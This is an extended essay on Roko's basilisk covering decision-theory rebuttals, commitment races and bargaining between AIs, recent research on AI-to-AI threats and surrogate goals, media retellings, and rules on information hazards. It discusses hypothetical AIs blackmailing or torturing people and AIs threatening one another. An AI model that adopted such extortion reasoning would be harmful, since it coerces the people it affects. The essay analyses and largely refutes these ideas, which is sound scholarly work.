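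Another possible reply is that the person and the AI are working through the same abstract argument, so their conclusions are linked without a detailed model, like those of two copies in the prisoner's dilemma. DiGiovanni, writing about bargaining between AIs, gives a reason to doubt this. Two agents who accept the same decision theory may still describe their situation differently, notice different evidence and take different shortcuts, so one agent's decision need not be strong evidence of the other's. This doubt is stronger for a human and a superintelligence, who have far less in common than two AIs.

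Yudkowsky also mentioned other obstacles but would not describe them, so nobody else can assess them. The two he did describe are enough to defeat Roko's version, since they hold whether or not the AI is benevolent and however few resources punishment takes.

### Refusing all threats

People can also protect themselves by deciding never to give in to threats. For someone who would refuse whatever the AI does, q equals q0, so an AI that predicts this has nothing to gain by threatening them. This defence works even if the person understands the AI perfectly, so it would still be useful if future AIs could show people exactly how they reason.

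The best objection is that many people have not adopted such a policy. Some are frightened and a few might comply, so an AI that sets one policy for all of humanity might still gain from a threat. But the inequality applies separately to each group the AI can tell apart. If it can identify those who refuse, it saves resources by leaving them alone. If it can't, they might suffer along with everyone else, but then the AI probably can't model individuals well enough for this kind of blackmail.

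Anyone who adopts the policy also has to decide what counts as a threat. A commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a LessWrong post, warned that people who try to follow the policy may ignore demands such as "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". The commenter proposed that a demand is a threat only if carrying out the stated consequence leaves the threatener worse off than never having made the demand. A bank that repossesses a house gets back some of its money, so it would repossess the house anyway. An AI that tortures people for not having helped it gets nothing back, so the basilisk is clearly a threat by this test.

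### Rival AIs and Pascal's wager

Roko considered one AI, but a rival AI might make the opposite threat and punish people for helping the first. It might do this because their goals conflict, or to discourage people from giving in to blackmail. Let p be the chance that the first AI comes to exist and punishes people who did not help it, and r the chance that the rival comes to exist and punishes people who helped the first. If both punishments are equally bad, helping the first AI makes you safer only if p is greater than r. Nobody has good evidence about which is greater.

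The basilisk argument is open to an objection that philosophers have long made to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is a good bet, because an infinite reward outweighs anything a believer might give up. His critics answer that a different god might punish believers, and that the argument gives no reason to prefer one god to another. In a related puzzle, which Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007, the stakes are finite but enormous. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in exchange for his wallet. The offer is so large that it seems a good deal even if there is only a minute chance that it is true. Someone who obeyed the basilisk because the punishment was so terrible would be reasoning like Bostrom's Pascal.

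Defenders of the basilisk answer that these cases differ because many people seriously expect a superintelligence, while nobody has much reason to expect that the mugger can keep his promise. They also argue that p should be greater than r because an AI that wants to exist is the simplest case and the first that people think of. But how easily people think of an AI has little to do with whether anyone will build it.

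The objection from rival AIs is still weaker than the one about bluffing, because it shows only that we don't know which threat is more likely. If the punishment is bad enough, even a slight difference in probability could matter, and a frightened person may feel sure they know which threat is more likely. Yudkowsky's objection avoids this problem because it implies that the AI has no reason to punish anyone.

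### Can an updateless agent be blackmailed?

Roko's argument fails mainly because humans know so little about future AIs. Advanced AIs might know a great deal about each other, so threats between them are a more serious possibility.

An updateless agent may not judge refusing threats to be the best policy. Suppose it loses 1 unit of utility if it gives in to a threat and 20 if it is punished. Some threateners leave an agent alone if they predict it will refuse, while others threaten and punish regardless. If 2% of threateners are of the second kind, an agent that refuses expects to lose 0.4 (2% of 20), which is better than losing 1 every time by giving in. If 10% are, an agent that refuses expects to lose 2, so giving in is better. The two policies are equally good at 5%, so whether the agent can be blackmailed depends on what it believed about threateners before it met any.

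A threatener who understands this has a reason to become stubborn. A commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes the two sides as facing the same problem. The target wants to refuse whatever the threatener does, so that threatening is pointless, while the threatener wants to threaten whatever the target does, so that refusing is pointless. Cooperation among many potential victims, for example, may favour the target, but the commenter thinks other factors may favour the threatener.

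No one has settled mathematically whether the basilisk argument works. One commenter asked whether anyone could state the theory precisely enough to derive how such games would end. Another recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party that this was an open problem.

### Commitment races

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a broader version of this problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. Each driver therefore wants to commit first, and if both throw away their wheels at once, they crash.

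Kokotajlo is concerned with agents who look only at the consequences of their choices and ignore how the situation arose. Such agents will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves. Each gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, even though all of them would do better if they all thought for longer first. In the acausal case, what matters is whether an agent commits before or after working out what the other will do, regardless of when either acts in clock time.

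In one of his examples, two AIs each modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair division, but they sometimes give different answers. When the AIs meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war. Neither meant to exploit anyone, but each had adopted a sensible-looking rule against threats before learning what the other would count as a threat.

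In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo wrote that he was not certain it was a big problem. He argued that even intelligent agents might commit too early, because they would have a motive to commit before they had become wise enough to do it well. Wei Dai wrote in a later discussion that he had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others who worked on it seemed to have got stuck at about the same place.

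### Yudkowsky's reply and its critics

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who act like idiots when another agent seems to have committed itself. He illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which two people can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it and get nothing if they don't. Suppose you think $5 each is fair, but the other player has committed to demanding $6. Yudkowsky would have you accept with a probability slightly under 5/6. Since 5/6 of $6 is $5, the other player can then expect slightly less than a fair offer would have earned. For a demand of $9, the probability would be slightly under 5/9.

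Yudkowsky's rule is less harsh than always refusing. If you always reject a demand for $6, both players get nothing. Under his rule you get $4 about five times in six, or about $3.33 on average, and the other player still has no reason to be greedy. It also doesn't matter when the other player committed, so racing to commit first gains nothing.

*how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* extends the rule to threats in general. Suppose that in a game of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash, and if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average. If the other driver has committed to going straight, the rule has you swerve 97% of the time, which gives the other driver about 1.85 on average, slightly less than the coin toss. The rule requires you to know what the threatener stands to gain, and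 if you have no idea, the post advises against giving in. Nobody knows the payoffs of a future AI, so on this advice nobody should give in to the basilisk.

DiGiovanni objects that the rule solves the whole problem only if everyone follows it. It removes the other player's reason to be greedy only if that player chooses a demand in response to your policy. You avoided choosing your policy in response to theirs so that they couldn't exploit you, and they may reason in the same way. They may fix their demand before considering you at all, because they expect most agents to accept a firm one. Two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are then playing a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each will hold firm if it expects the other to give in, and nothing guarantees that their expectations match.

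DiGiovanni also discusses an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky, in which each side makes a series of offers that are a little worse for both until the two sides meet. An AI that expects its opponent to back down may refuse to take part, because once it agreed, the opponent would no longer fear a costly fight and might demand more. The opponent could promise not to, but it would then have to prove how it would have behaved without the procedure. DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks people are too confident in these particular reasons for expecting it.

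Commenters on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* found other gaps. One asked what you should do about a boulder rolling towards your car. You should swerve, because your policy doesn't affect what a boulder does, but then an agent can gain by making itself look like a boulder. A defender of the rule replied that you should swerve for natural boulders but not for those that someone sent to influence you, which requires you to tell them apart.

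Repeated offers are also a problem for the rule. Suppose you apply it once and afterwards accept nothing worse than a fair split. A greedy player can demand $9, get it about half the time, and otherwise settle for $5, averaging about $7. You could ignore all offers except the last, but people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as learning that the goods are worth more than they thought. Nobody in the discussion had a method that allowed for honest improvements and could not be exploited.

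Kokotajlo agreed with much of Yudkowsky's reply. He thought that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle such cases well, but he was not confident that the AIs people actually build would be among them. An immature AI might learn cruder ideas about bargaining from its surroundings and make commitments based on them before it learned better.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still working on these problems, mostly for AIs that can communicate or inspect each other. DiGiovanni points out that such AIs don't need an acausal theory to cooperate, since each can read the other's program and commit to cooperating if the program meets its conditions. They can threaten each other in the same way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that letting AIs make credible commitments may also let them make credible threats. Ransomware, for example, works better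 if the attacker can prove that they will restore the victim's data after payment. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites a similar result from 2023, that agents' ability to simulate each other can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), posted in April 2025, tried to solve the acausal version. It argued that an agent could easily resist acausal influence by making its commitments before simulating anyone else. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and said that commitment races might remain a serious problem. He still hoped that his method could stop a small clash between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

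The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has taken a more modest approach. It held a workshop in February 2026 and published a research agenda in April, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before discovering that their demands are incompatible.

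A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, an AI could design its successor to care slightly more about a surrogate goal than about the AI's original goal, so that threateners target the surrogate instead. If a threat is carried out, it does less damage to what the AI originally cared about. The successor must make the same concessions the original AI would have made, or the change would leave the threatener worse off. This would make failed bargaining less harmful without anyone having to agree on what is fair.

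None of this work rescues Roko's argument, because it concerns agents who can learn much more about each other than a human can learn about a future AI. But the argument and the research draw on the same ideas. A policy of refusing all threats is one of the best answers to the basilisk, and it is also an acausal commitment that a civilisation might one day have to consider. Commitment races are a reason not to adopt such a policy carelessly. A theory of how to resist threats could be very useful, although Yudkowsky thought that ideas like Roko's could do nobody any good. He may have been right about frightening stories of torture, but people who had learned to avoid the basilisk, or to laugh at it, could easily have treated that theory the same way.

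## How the press and popular culture told the story

Most people who know of Roko's basilisk heard about it from people outside LessWrong. LessWrong had no page on the subject until late 2015, so journalists, musicians and television writers relied largely on what RationalWiki's editors had pieced together. The retellings tended to leave out that Roko was arguing against building the AI and that most of his readers had rejected the argument.

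### RationalWiki's versions

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage on the episode to RationalWiki's article about LessWrong. The passage, reproduced on the Alignment Forum, described an idea so horrible that moderators deleted any post containing it, and claimed that simply knowing the idea made it more likely to come true. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor wrote. The passage didn't mention punishment, donations or decision theory. The editor had apparently assumed that if Yudkowsky suppressed an idea, LessWrong's members must accept it.

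At first, people usually called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post", according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. A commenter on the post had compared Roko's idea to the basilisk in David Langford's 1988 story *BLIT*, an image that kills anyone who looks at it. In early 2011 another LessWrong member coined the name "Roko's basilisk". Unlike the old name, which referred to a moderator's ban, the new one implied that the argument harms its readers, which was disputed.

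The passage grew into a separate article. David Gerard, who posted on LessWrong until 2014, was one of its main editors and revised it hundreds of times from early 2013. It became far more informative than the first version. By 2021 the editors stated that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky claimed the basilisk was real, though "they do advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it". They also kept a copy of Roko's deleted post, which later writers needed. But they still mocked the whole subject, advising readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer".

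### A warning retold as an appeal for money

When Rob Bensinger announced on LessWrong in October 2015 that the ban was over, he also tried to correct the story. Roko had offered the threat of punishment as a reason not to build the AI, but many people retold it as a reason to help build it. Bensinger compared this to confusing "if P, then Q" with "P, therefore Q".

Bensinger traced the mistake to RationalWiki, whose editors at the time described the basilisk as an argument people used to win support, or even donations, for particular ideas about AI. They gave no example of anyone using it this way, but other sites repeated the claim. A writer for Outer Places portrayed Roko as urging everyone to appease an all-powerful AI, and Business Insider told readers they had better help the robots. By 2021 RationalWiki claimed only that the basilisk "suggests" people should give support, a milder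 claim that still reverses Roko's conclusion. Further down in its article, RationalWiki correctly reports that he wanted SIAI to choose a different goal for its AI.

The false version is a much more serious accusation because it implies that a charity's supporters were threatening people for money. In fact, one forum member had posted a bad argument against the charity's plans. Still, the mistake was easy to make. Roko's writing was dense and he gave his conclusion in the comments, while the post itself offered donors a way to satisfy the AI with a lottery ticket. Anyone who saw only the famous passage about punishment could take it for a reason to donate.

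Bensinger's other correction was that LessWrong's members had promptly rejected Roko's argument. He was defending his own forum, but the evidence mostly supports him. RationalWiki's article gives the results of a 2016 survey that asked LessWrong's current and former readers whether the basilisk had ever made them anxious. Of 1,606 people, 1,275 (79%) said no, 142 (9%) said yes, and 189 said yes but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, and anxiety isn't the same as belief, but more of them would presumably have been worried if most members had accepted the argument. One exception was Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of Yudkowsky's institute, who wrote in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously.

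These errors lasted partly because the ban kept members from easily correcting them on their own site. In November 2014, in the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd*, one member noted that RationalWiki's article was at the top of Google's results and proposed a page on what members actually thought. Another complained that the official position was buried in long comment threads, which would persuade fewer people than a well-formatted article, even a misleading one. LessWrong did not publish such a page for almost another year.

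The reports of distress also grew as people repeated them. Roko had written that one person had nightmares. The New York Observer later printed a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown, and Wikipedia's article on LessWrong at one point attributed to Yudkowsky the claim that several readers had suffered one. A former Wikipedia administrator objected that none of the three cited sources supported this. But Yudkowsky was partly responsible, since he had mentioned psychological damage to several readers in his deletion notice without saying what it was.

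### Slate and xkcd

On 17 July 2014 the columnist David Auerbach wrote about the basilisk in "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", an article for the online magazine Slate. He understood Yudkowsky's motive better than many later writers did. In the passages that the Alignment Forum quotes, Auerbach explained that Yudkowsky had censored the topic because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected such an AI to exist. Yudkowsky gave much the same explanation on Reddit three weeks later.

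Auerbach was less reliable on decision theory. He wrote that people who commit to timeless decision theory make the blackmail more likely by thinking about it, because the AI would see that blackmail works on them. This assumes that people who follow the theory would give in. Yudkowsky believes they would refuse, and nobody has formally proved either claim, so Auerbach treated an open question as a known defect of the theory.

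Auerbach wrote that some members of LessWrong accepted all the premises, and quoted a friend's remark that believing in the basilisk may be a "referendum on autism". Bensinger objected that Auerbach had not addressed how many members, if any, believed in it. The friend's joke encourages readers to ask what is wrong with people who discuss such arguments, and it could embarrass someone who studies acausal threats to show that they fail. This kind of ridicule seems more likely to deter researchers than any other in the well-known coverage.

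The webcomic xkcd followed in November with a strip about the AI-box experiment, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. The basilisk appears only in the text shown when a reader hovers over the picture. A member commenting in *Todays xkcd* was annoyed that many people would now meet the AI-box problem alongside an "extremely speculative idea" that they were supposed to laugh at. Another hoped to interest the new visitors in the mathematical problems that Yudkowsky's institute worked on. The first member was predicting that ridicule of the basilisk might spread to the AI-box problem, which is a separate subject from acausal reasoning.

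Yudkowsky responded on Reddit's xkcd forum with a long comment attacking RationalWiki. The forum's moderators removed it, pointing out that the strip had not mentioned RationalWiki. Links to Yudkowsky's explanation led to a deleted comment until the moderators restored an edited version.

### Songs, television and religion

The Canadian musician Grimes named a character Rococo Basilisk in her 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood". She said the character was doomed to eternal torture by an AI but was also a bit like Marie Antoinette. Her basilisk is the AI's victim, whereas in the usual story the basilisk is the argument or the AI. In 2018 Elon Musk thought of the same pun, found that Grimes had already used it and wrote to her. Their romance brought the basilisk into celebrity news. When Grimes released "We Appreciate Power" later that year, her publicists joked that listening to the song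 would make future AI overlords less likely to delete your offspring.

An article in The Conversation used the romance to explain the basilisk to a general audience. According to the article, torturing people who had opposed the AI's creation would deter resistance. In Roko's version, the targets had not resisted, and many had given money, but not enough. The article also quoted Yudkowsky's reply to Roko, but skipped from its opening insult to a later passage about dangerous thoughts. In the omitted part, Yudkowsky recommended accepting beneficial acausal trades and ignoring blackmail, and doubted that anyone knew enough to be blackmailed. Without it, he seems only to be shouting at Roko for revealing a terrible secret.

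Television writers simplified the argument further. In a 2018 episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, the programmer Gilfoyle decides to work on an AI because he thinks future AIs will punish anyone who didn't help them. Bensinger had described this error three years earlier. It works well as comedy because it gives a character an absurd reason to act. Roko's actual conclusion, that a charity should change its proposed goal for an AI, would be much harder to use.

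Other writers were more interested in the basilisk's resemblance to religion. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), treats it as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form even if the people who hold them don't consider them religious. Her bibliography lists LessWrong's own page, RationalWiki and Slate, and she cites Roko's post from RationalWiki's saved copy. A writer at the popular science blog The Last Word on Nothing said more bluntly that the basilisk's offer is basically the one most religions make.

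Whether or not the argument works, the comparison with religion may help explain why a few people were so frightened by it. But the comparison is a poor guide to the theory. RationalWiki's editors liken acausal trade to prayer, yet a person can pray without believing that God needs anything from them, whereas each party to an acausal trade must have something the other wants. A reader who knows only the religious version would have no reason to think there was a technical question to study.

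### The Zizians

The basilisk returned to the news in 2025, when US prosecutors brought murder charges against people associated with a small group known as the Zizians. A charge does not prove guilt, and neither does a reported link to the group. The group takes its name from Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had been on the fringes of the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong. The New York Times reported that LaSota was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk, and quoted her blog. She had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe.

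Calling LaSota's fear "Roko's basilisk" hides the fact that it differs from Roko's scenario and in one respect reverses it. Roko imagined a benevolent AI punishing people who did too little to save the world, whereas LaSota feared that hostile AIs would punish her for trying to save it. Critics use this kind of rival threat to show that a frightened person has no reason to obey either AI, but it only gave LaSota something else to fear.

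LaSota's blog post is better evidence of distress than the rumours about breakdowns, because it is her own account. It supports Yudkowsky's worry that ideas of this kind can frighten people even if the reasoning is bad, but it does not show that decision theory caused any violence. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to LessWrong, attributed the group's beliefs instead to all-or-nothing thinking, in which AI will either solve every problem or kill everyone. People can think like that without having heard of acausal reasoning, and Salamon said it was already part of the way towards a doomsday cult.

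### The basilisk in 2026

By 2026 the basilisk had become a way to attack the AI industry. In September two people from the AI company Anthropic, one of whom was leaving, wrote on social media that AI might kill everyone within about a decade. The journalist Albert Burneko answered them in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026). He described the basilisk as a thought experiment popular among rationalists, futurists and effective altruists, whom he called "the most exhausting humans who ever lived". He presented it as an argument that it is wise to help create the AI.

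Burneko's main objection was that the basilisk treats the future as fixed, so that people can only react to it. He thought AI companies were using their warnings similarly, to make everyone discuss how to build the technology instead of whether to build it. This is a reasonable criticism of the version he described, but after sixteen years of retelling, that version used Roko's name for an attitude Roko had argued against. Roko had seen the prospect of a threatening AI as a reason not to build it, which is much closer to Burneko's own position.

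The Skeptic's *Our universe is not just a computer simulation* (October 2026) mocks technology billionaires who think that we live in a simulation, but it does not dismiss the philosophy. Its author, Michael Marshall, calls thought experiments a useful tool. He begins with Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon, which raise the same doubt about whether the world is real, so readers learn that the question has a respectable history. Press accounts of the basilisk seldom provide this kind of background.

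### Was this a Streisand effect?

RationalWiki's editors and LessWrong's own account both describe the ban as an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. The effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. There is little data to test whether the ban had this effect. The only measure of public attention is a remark in RationalWiki's article that the name "Roko's basilisk" began to trend on Google in late 2012.

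That was more than two years after the deletion, so the ban did not make the story famous immediately. Search data also misses the first months, when the name did not yet exist. Even in 2018, according to Grimes, Musk was the first person in three years to understand her joke. The story seems to have reached a wide audience slowly, through RationalWiki, then Slate and xkcd, and later Musk.

Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's post probably made the press coverage possible. According to RationalWiki, LessWrong members often posted silly extrapolations of the forum's ideas, and others almost always voted them down and ignored them. They might well have treated Roko's post the same way if Yudkowsky had left it alone. The early coverage was mostly about his reaction, which outsiders could follow without knowing any decision theory.

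One LessWrong member argued in 2015 that cases like this make censorship look less effective than it is, because nobody hears about the attempts that succeed. He described a Reddit forum whose software had removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. This is a good objection to the general rule that suppression backfires, but the removal in this case could not have been quiet, because Yudkowsky had rebuked Roko in capital letters before a large audience and then announced the ban.

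If the ban did produce a Streisand effect, it mainly spread the story of a vengeful AI. Far more people heard that story, but few of the retellings would have taught them what an acausal commitment is.

### What five retellings explain

The table compares five accounts from different years by how each one explains the argument.

| Account | Does it state Roko's argument correctly? | Does it mention decision theory as an academic subject? | Does it separate acausal trade from the threat? |
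| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RationalWiki's first passage, 2010 | No, it gives no argument | No | No |
| RationalWiki's article, as of 2021 | Mostly, but it opens by treating the argument as a reason to give support | Yes, briefly | Yes, but it mocks both |
| Slate, 2014 | Partly; it explains the threat but misjudges the theory | Not clearly enough, in Bensinger's view | No, it calls the blackmail a "sort of trade" |
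| The Conversation, 2018 | Partly; the AI punishes people who resisted it | It mentions game theory | No, it mentions only blackmail |
| Defector, 2026 | Partly; the argument becomes advice to build the AI | No | No |

RationalWiki, one of LessWrong's harshest critics, gave the fullest explanation of the five. It is also the only one that ridicules acausal trade itself, comparing it to prayer and listing among the basilisk's doubtful assumptions that acausal trade "is even a meaningful concept". The other four make fun of the threat, LessWrong or the AI industry. This is weak evidence that mockery of the basilisk spread to acausal reasoning in general, but RationalWiki was the main source on the subject for several years, so it probably had more influence than its being one of five accounts suggests.

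The more common problem is omission. Most of these accounts leave the impression that only commenters on an internet forum discuss decision theory. Bensinger asked his readers to imagine a similar case, a devastating attack on string theory written for people who had never heard of it. Even if the critic is right, those readers shouldn't come away thinking that only commenters on some physics forum discuss the theory. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a 2020 blog post, did better, pointing out that Newcomb's problem matters for AI because programmers would have to decide how a machine should handle it.

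Five prominent accounts are too few to establish how common these faults were across all the coverage. Still, they show that a newcomer could easily meet acausal reasoning first as a joke, and might reasonably be embarrassed to raise it with colleagues. But these articles were for the general public, and a decision theorist who had read Nozick or Lewis would not have learned about the field from Slate. Finding out whether the jokes deterred anyone would require evidence from people who might otherwise have worked on acausal reasoning.

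## Rules on dangerous information

Ridicule is not the only way the basilisk could have discouraged work on acausal commitments. People who took the subject seriously may have kept quiet because they accepted a rule against spreading dangerous ideas. LessWrong and several organisations close to it have such rules, though most of them came from worries about biological weapons or about speeding up AI rather than from the basilisk.

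### Yudkowsky's rule

Yudkowsky gave a general rule when he explained the deletion in 2014. He said that nobody should post a possible hazard that can't benefit anyone, however unlikely the harm, and that experts should not even explain why the idea fails, in case someone sees how to repair it. In passages quoted on the Alignment Forum, he compared posting the basilisk to the vandalism in David Langford's story, where villains spray-paint a harmful image on walls and decent people try to remove it.

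The first part is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Suppose an idea has probability p of causing harm H, and posting it brings benefit b. Posting is worthwhile only if b > pH. If b is zero, posting is not worthwhile for any p above zero, so nobody has to estimate p. If b is even slightly positive, the decision depends on the size of p. The rule therefore depends on the claim that the idea has no benefit at all.

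Roko's post doesn't clearly meet that condition. He was criticising the goal that SIAI planned to give its AI, and if he had been right, the people at SIAI badly needed to know. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that Roko should have told them privately. *Bioinfohazards* (Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, 2019), a guide to discussing biological risks, similarly notes that telling one key researcher sometimes achieves almost all the benefit of sharing an idea and avoids most of the risk. On this view, Roko's idea could have been useful, but posting it publicly had little benefit because a private message would have informed SIAI just as well.

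A private message can't replace a public refutation, because the writer doesn't know the people who need it. In the 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers, 142 of 1,606 said the basilisk had made them anxious. Suppose a clear explanation of why it fails reaches 10,000 similar people and spares each anxious reader one bad day, for a benefit of about 880 days. Suppose also that a repaired version of the argument would give all 10,000 readers ten bad days each, or 100,000 in total. The explanation is then worth publishing if the chance that it leads someone to repair the argument is below about 0.9%.

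Yudkowsky would presumably say that H is far larger than this, because in the worst case a superintelligence tortures people. With a large enough H, even a one-in-a-trillion chance outweighs 880 bad days. But open discussion might also prevent a disaster of that size, by helping a civilisation work out how to resist threats before it faces any. If s is the chance that discussion prevents the disaster and p is the chance that discussion causes it, discussion is worthwhile when s is greater than p, whatever the value of H. Nobody knows either number. A cautious person who treats s as zero but not p makes the mistake that critics find in Pascal's wager, where one enormous stake seems decisive only because the others have been left out.

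The second part of the rule has another drawback. Experts will stay silent whether they think an argument is dangerous or nonsense, and a frightened reader will probably assume they think it is dangerous. Nobody can correct an expert's mistake without hearing the reasoning. Crawford and colleagues complain of the same problem in biosecurity, where "the cry of 'Info hazard!' shuts down discussion by fiat" and people withhold their reasons because those might be hazardous too. Yudkowsky broke this part of his own rule in 2014 by explaining why an AI would rather bluff. Nobody seems to have used his explanation to construct a working threat in the twelve years since.

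### Bostrom's typology

The concept of an information hazard is older than Roko's post. Nick Bostrom's draft paper *Information Hazards* (2009) was online seven months before Roko posted and already contained the definition and the whole typology, although LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page says that he coined the term in a 2011 paper. The 2011 version of *Information Hazards* kept both the definition and the typology. Bostrom added thanks to Stuart Armstrong, who had written about acausal blackmail since the draft, but left his own passage on blackmail unchanged.

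Bostrom uses the term "commitment hazard" for the risk that learning something will weaken your ability to commit yourself credibly. A blackmailer can't influence a target who doesn't know about the threat, but the target becomes vulnerable on learning of it. Bostrom's other example is a driver in a game of Chicken who puts on a blindfold, which forces the opponent to give way, as throwing out the steering wheel would. The blackmail case closely resembles what Yudkowsky feared in 2010, although Bostrom was writing about ordinary blackmailers who can send a message.

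Bostrom also describes an evocation hazard, the risk that a vivid account sets off mental processes that a dry one would not. The nightmares that Yudkowsky also wanted to prevent fit this category.

Bostrom's signaling hazard resembles the harm that people suspect the basilisk of causing. Some topics attract crackpots, so able researchers avoid them to protect their reputations, or approach them with needlessly heavy formalism that crackpots find hard to imitate. Important research may then go undone. Acausal reasoning was strange enough to have this problem even without Roko's post, so if a researcher avoided it for fear of looking foolish, the basilisk may not have been the reason.

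Bostrom is much less restrictive than Yudkowsky. "In many cases, the best response is no response", he writes, meaning that people should act as though the hazard did not exist. He thinks that the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms, and that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. He adds that clumsy suppression tends to backfire, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Where the danger comes from partial information, he suggests that providing more may be the remedy. But he does not claim that openness is always best, and he leaves the general policy question undecided.

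Convergence Analysis explains that an information hazard is a risk of some harm, and that the benefits of sharing the information may outweigh that risk. So calling an idea an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it. Yudkowsky's case against publishing such ideas also relied on the claim that they have no benefit.

The Alignment Forum's article on the basilisk repeats Bostrom's "no response" remark and advises anyone who holds a serious information hazard to be careful about suppressing it visibly. People therefore also learned from the episode to avoid heavy-handed secrecy, though the article warns that one unusual incident may not support any strong conclusion.

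### Written policies and where they came from

LessWrong's deletion policy is the rule most closely connected to the episode. Yudkowsky wrote it around 2012, while the ban was still in force, to set down the informal rules he had been following. One clause, broad enough to cover the basilisk, let moderators delete posts on a topic other than rationality if members had kept discussing it after being asked to stop. A separate section dealt with information hazards, but one reader complained that it did not address the basilisk, which moderators were still removing. According to this reader, the section excluded mental health reasons, although nightmares had been one of Yudkowsky's original reasons for the ban. The policy left it largely unclear what members could write about acausal threats.

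Yudkowsky illustrated information hazards with a *Pokémon* episode whose flashing lights could cause seizures. He wrote that 685 children went to hospital, most of them after seeing the lights in news reports. Readers checked this claim and found it doubtful. One cited an account in which 618 children had reached hospital before the evening news repeated the sequence, and an unknown number followed later. Yudkowsky's example of why people shouldn't repeat dangerous material was probably wrong, and readers discovered this because they were free to discuss it.

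Later policies mostly address a different danger. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as SIAI was by then called, announced that it would keep most new research private unless it had a particular reason to publish. This could keep MIRI's work on decision theory private, but its main concern was that its insights might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

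In March 2020 Ben Pace, a LessWrong moderator, wrote *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* after someone asked whether he should delete a post criticising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's response to the coronavirus. He named AI capabilities and bioweapons among the areas where secrecy might matter. In July 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal policy on hazardous information, which gave as its example anything that brings forward the arrival of human-level AI. Yudkowsky was one of many people who gave feedback on that policy, so his views may have influenced it, but its stated purpose is unrelated to acausal threats.

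Biosecurity is a separate source of these norms. Crawford and colleagues describe a community that tells newcomers to stay away from biological risks, because speculating about weapons might inspire terrorists. They recommend Bostrom's paper and an article on biotechnology by Gregory Lewis as background. People in this field had good reasons, unrelated to Roko's basilisk, to fear publishing details of a pathogen.

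These policies also address a different kind of harm. People fear that information about a pathogen or an AI technique will be used against others, whereas the fear about the basilisk was that readers would endanger themselves by understanding it. By July 2022 Yudkowsky was asking people not to use "infohazard" for information that is "collectively destructive", which suggests that many of them now associated the word with dangerous technology.

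The dates of LessWrong's posts on information hazards support the same conclusion. Of the 58 posts listed under that tag, 53 date from November 2017 or later, more than seven years after the ban. More than a dozen of the titles concern AI research, and only two mention the basilisk or acausal reasoning. The list is rough evidence, since members may have tagged old posts less thoroughly and a title describes only part of what a post covers. One of the two, a 2022 post on whether acausal extortion is possible, had a score of −20. The moderators had evidently left it up, but its score was unlikely to encourage similar posts.

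The Center on Long-Term Risk studies threats between AIs, so it has more reason than most organisations to worry about this kind of hazard. Yet its April 2026 agenda openly describes how two AIs could lock themselves into incompatible demands and how surrogate goals could make threats less harmful. The Center may keep other work private, but it does not follow a rule against all detailed discussion of threats.

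The episode led directly to the ban and to Yudkowsky's 2014 statement of his rule, and it probably influenced the deletion policy. The rule itself may partly predate the episode, since Roko's former roommate wrote in 2010 that Yudkowsky had already held views on the issue. The basilisk is at most a famous illustration for the later policies.

### Arguments for openness

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about when acausal trade is feasible, argued for discussing it openly in his essay "Acausal normalcy" (2023). He believes there are no powerful information hazards about acausal trade "that stand up to clear and circumspect reasoning". A few people had told him that the subject had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He attributed this to writers focusing too much on the worst trades and too little on normal ones.

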